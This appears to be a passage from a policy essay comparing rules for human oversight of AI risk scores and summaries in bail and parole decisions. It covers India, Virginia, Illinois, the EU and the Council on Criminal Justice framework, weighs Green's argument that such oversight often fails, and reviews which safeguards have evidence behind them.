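India's former chief justice, D.Y. Chandrachud, would go further than any of these rules. In a speech on November 28, 2026, which Jha, in *Bail can't be based on probability scores*, reported, he proposed five tests for AI in courts:

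- Human judges keep control of decisions.
- Courts use no AI probability scores in matters of personal liberty.
- Litigants learn when a court has used AI in their case.
- The technology reaches people without digital access.
- Secure systems protect court data.

A tool that fails any of the tests would have no place in a courtroom. Read literally, the second test rules out showing a judge a computer-generated risk score, even if the judge is free to ignore it. The speech has no legal force, but the High Court of Kerala has a binding policy, issued in July 2025, that bars the state's district judges from using AI to reach findings or judgments. India's courts are under pressure to save time, with more than 60 million cases pending.

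### The Council on Criminal Justice's framework

The most detailed American guidance is the Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026), written by a task force led by Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of Texas. It defines human oversight as meaningful when the reviewer has six things: access to information, enough time, training, authority to override, documentation and accountability.

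An agency following the framework first asks whether a use is unacceptable. Among other things, it checks whether the system makes decisions about liberty without the possibility of substantial human review, or takes away the right to contest a decision. Louisiana's bar does the first and probably the second. Under the framework, an agency should drop such a system unless it can fix the problem.

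Any tool that influences bail or parole counts as "substantial risk". It should have independent validation, a pilot of at least six months, published reports on how often people override it and why, and a full reassessment every year. Agencies should write a policy for chatbots and other general-purpose tools, which staff often adopt informally.

The framework is voluntary, and its introduction invites users to adapt it. It also cannot help an agency that has to obey a statute. *Critical Case Studies* (Roberts, 2026) introduces three case studies that the council published in September 2026. They apply the framework to police tools that draft reports, public defenders' use of general-purpose AI, and software that classifies state prisoners. None is about a judge or a parole board, although judges read the kind of reports discussed in the first. The studies use hypothetical situations to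 show how an agency might reason, so they are not evidence that the safeguards work.

The table compares what each set of rules would do:

| Rule | Judge signs in seconds | Statute bars a parole hearing | Judge reads only an AI summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, original bill | Partly, by requiring written reasons | Probably catches an existing bar, but not a later one | No |
| Virginia, enacted law | No | Probably not | No |
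| Illinois | In theory, but hard to prove | No, covers only pretrial release | No |
| EU rules | Partly, from December 2027, through training and design | Requires a route to human intervention | Possibly, from December 2027 |
| Chandrachud's tests (no legal force) | Yes, by removing the score | Yes | Partly, by telling the parties |
| Council on Criminal Justice (voluntary) | Yes, if the agency checks | Yes, but cannot override a statute | Yes, if the court adopts a suitable policy |

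The only rules in the table that clearly cover all three situations are voluntary. RAND's *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026) suggests that the gaps exist partly because policymakers often treat very different tools as a single category. A law written with risk scores in mind can easily fail to cover a summary.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green, then a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that even a well-drafted rule depends on people spotting an algorithm's mistakes, which they often can't do. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, but they then ask the same staff to find its errors, which is harder than making a prediction themselves.

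The experiments that Green reviews suggest that people often reject good advice from algorithms and accept bad advice. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine, and explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight relative to other considerations when they saw a risk assessment.

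His second objection is that oversight rules make bad tools look safe. An agency can advertise an algorithm as more objective than its staff, then answer criticism by pointing out that the staff have the final say. If something goes wrong, the official who trusted the tool takes the blame instead of the people who bought it. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the city's police chief, who had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work.

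Green does not want to remove people from decisions. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that staff can oversee it and that their decisions improve. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. His model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

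Under this scheme, an algorithm's role would depend on how reliable it is and how much the decision needs individual judgment. Bail needs a lot of judgment, so a tool could have a role only if it was reliable and rigorous research showed that it helped.

### How well does the argument hold up?

Judges reject risk scores much more often than people who worry about rubber-stamping might expect. In the Utah trial, they went against the PSA's recommendation in about half the cases where they could see it. Green knew that judges often override scores, and argued that they usually do harm when they do, by detaining people the tool would release and by treating Black defendants more harshly.

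Green's claim is too sweeping in light of later research. Overrides made outcomes worse in the mid-Atlantic city, but in Dane County they prevented much needless cash bail. Green also cites a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. People can oversee some tools in some places, which is a reason to test oversight locally, as he proposes.

A human decision also has value apart from catching errors. Alonzo Allen's parole panel in Louisiana would have been right to hear the warden's evidence even if parole boards were, on average, slightly worse than the score at predicting who would return to prison. So a rule that guarantees a hearing can be worth having even if it does not improve predictions.

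Blame can also shift away from judges, if Albright is right that a recommendation protects them from it. Both effects could occur in the same court, with the judge citing the recommendation and the agency blaming the judge. A law that only requires a human decision does not establish who is responsible for a bad tool.

Green's alternative also has a weakness, because elected officials can approve a bad system. Louisiana's legislature voted for its parole bar in public, and Virginia's legislature weakened its oversight bill before passing it. The first stage of his proposal might have done more good in Louisiana, because it would have required the state to produce evidence that TIGER was fit for excluding people from parole.

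### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm's advice if they had to reach a preliminary decision first. The experiments did not involve judges deciding real cases, and a judge who has committed to a view may dismiss a useful score. But recording preliminary decisions would also give courts information they now lack about how scores affect judges. Suppose a judge's final decisions match the recommendation in 950 of 1,000 cases. If the preliminary decisions matched it in 940, the score may have changed very little. If they matched it in only 700, at least 250 decisions moved towards the recommendation after the judge saw it, and a court could examine whether those changes were sensible.

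Hayes's original bill required written reasons for following the AI's advice as well as for rejecting it. The Council on Criminal Justice asks for reasons only when someone overrides the system. That makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, which is the wrong incentive if the aim is to reduce automation bias. Requiring reasons for both would remove that incentive, although busy judges may paste in the same sentence every time. Green includes written justifications for overrides among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate.

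Published override rates show how often judges depart from an algorithm's recommendation. Some European guidance treats near-constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. But a good tool should have a low override rate, and pressure to disagree more often could make decisions worse. The rates are more useful when broken down, for example by race, because a single citywide rate would have hidden the racial gap in New York City judges' overrides.

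**Independent recalculation** has the best evidence behind it, because the federal prison system's software check found many mismatched risk levels. It doesn't depend on a judge noticing errors, and it is easy to do for a formula like the PSA's. It can't catch a wrong fact unless someone also checks the form against the original records, and it can't show whether the policy attached to the score is fair.

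The council's definition of oversight includes "sufficient time" but doesn't specify a minimum. Dane County scored up to 30 people on an average court day. Deciding 30 cases would take an hour and a half at three minutes each, or five hours at ten minutes each, so setting a minimum is mostly a question of money. Logging how long each file stays open would cost less, and the online system that Utah's judges use could do this. A time of eight seconds would show that the judge had not read the file, but a file could also stay open for ten minutes without being read.

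**A right to a hearing** is the only one of these measures that deals directly with Louisiana's bar. Many of the laws in Green's survey let people request human review after an automated decision, but he points out that people may not know how to ask and the harm may already have happened. A prisoner should not have to discover and appeal a disqualifying score before a board will listen. The hearing could be short, and the board could still give the score weight.

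**Expiry dates.** The council recommends reassessing substantial-risk tools every year, and California requires agencies to validate pretrial tools every three years. Under either arrangement, a tool can stay in use if the review is late or poor. With an expiry date, it would lapse unless the agency produced new results. Signs of drift in the federal prison score are a reason to test regularly, but there is little evidence on whether expiry dates improve tools. A lapse could also do harm if it ended a program that releases people automatically, so the law should specify what happens when a tool lapses.

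None of these measures would reliably help when a judge reads only a summary. A court could require each statement in the summary to link to the page it came from. The links would make checking faster but would not show what the software had left out. The court could also occasionally give judges a summary of a closed case with an important fact missing, to see whether they open the file.

### Should courts abandon scores instead?

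Some critics think better supervision would not address the main problem. Green reports that opponents of pretrial scores argue the basic injustices of these scores would remain even if the scores became more accurate. A judge who checks every entry in a criminal record cannot correct for the policing that produced it. Effective oversight could even make a tool harder to remove, because an agency could claim to have dealt with the objections.

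Green's own position is less absolute. He would ban some uses outright, and would drop any tool so flawed that officials trust it only if people override it often. He also argues that governments can drop a tool and still make reforms. For example, a state could change its bail laws to require release for a list of minor charges, without estimating anyone's risk.

The main argument against abolishing scores is that doing so would not fix inconsistency like that of Harris County's magistrates. It would also remove a public standard that defence lawyers can use when a judge demands bail from someone at low risk.

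The trials suggest roughly what would happen if courts stopped using the PSA. Dane County would probably lose little, because the PSA had no measurable effect on outcomes there, and it would save its assessors' time. In Utah, judges who did not see the PSA released about five fewer people in every 100 without cash bail. A law requiring release for minor charges might free at least as many people, but the trial did not test one.
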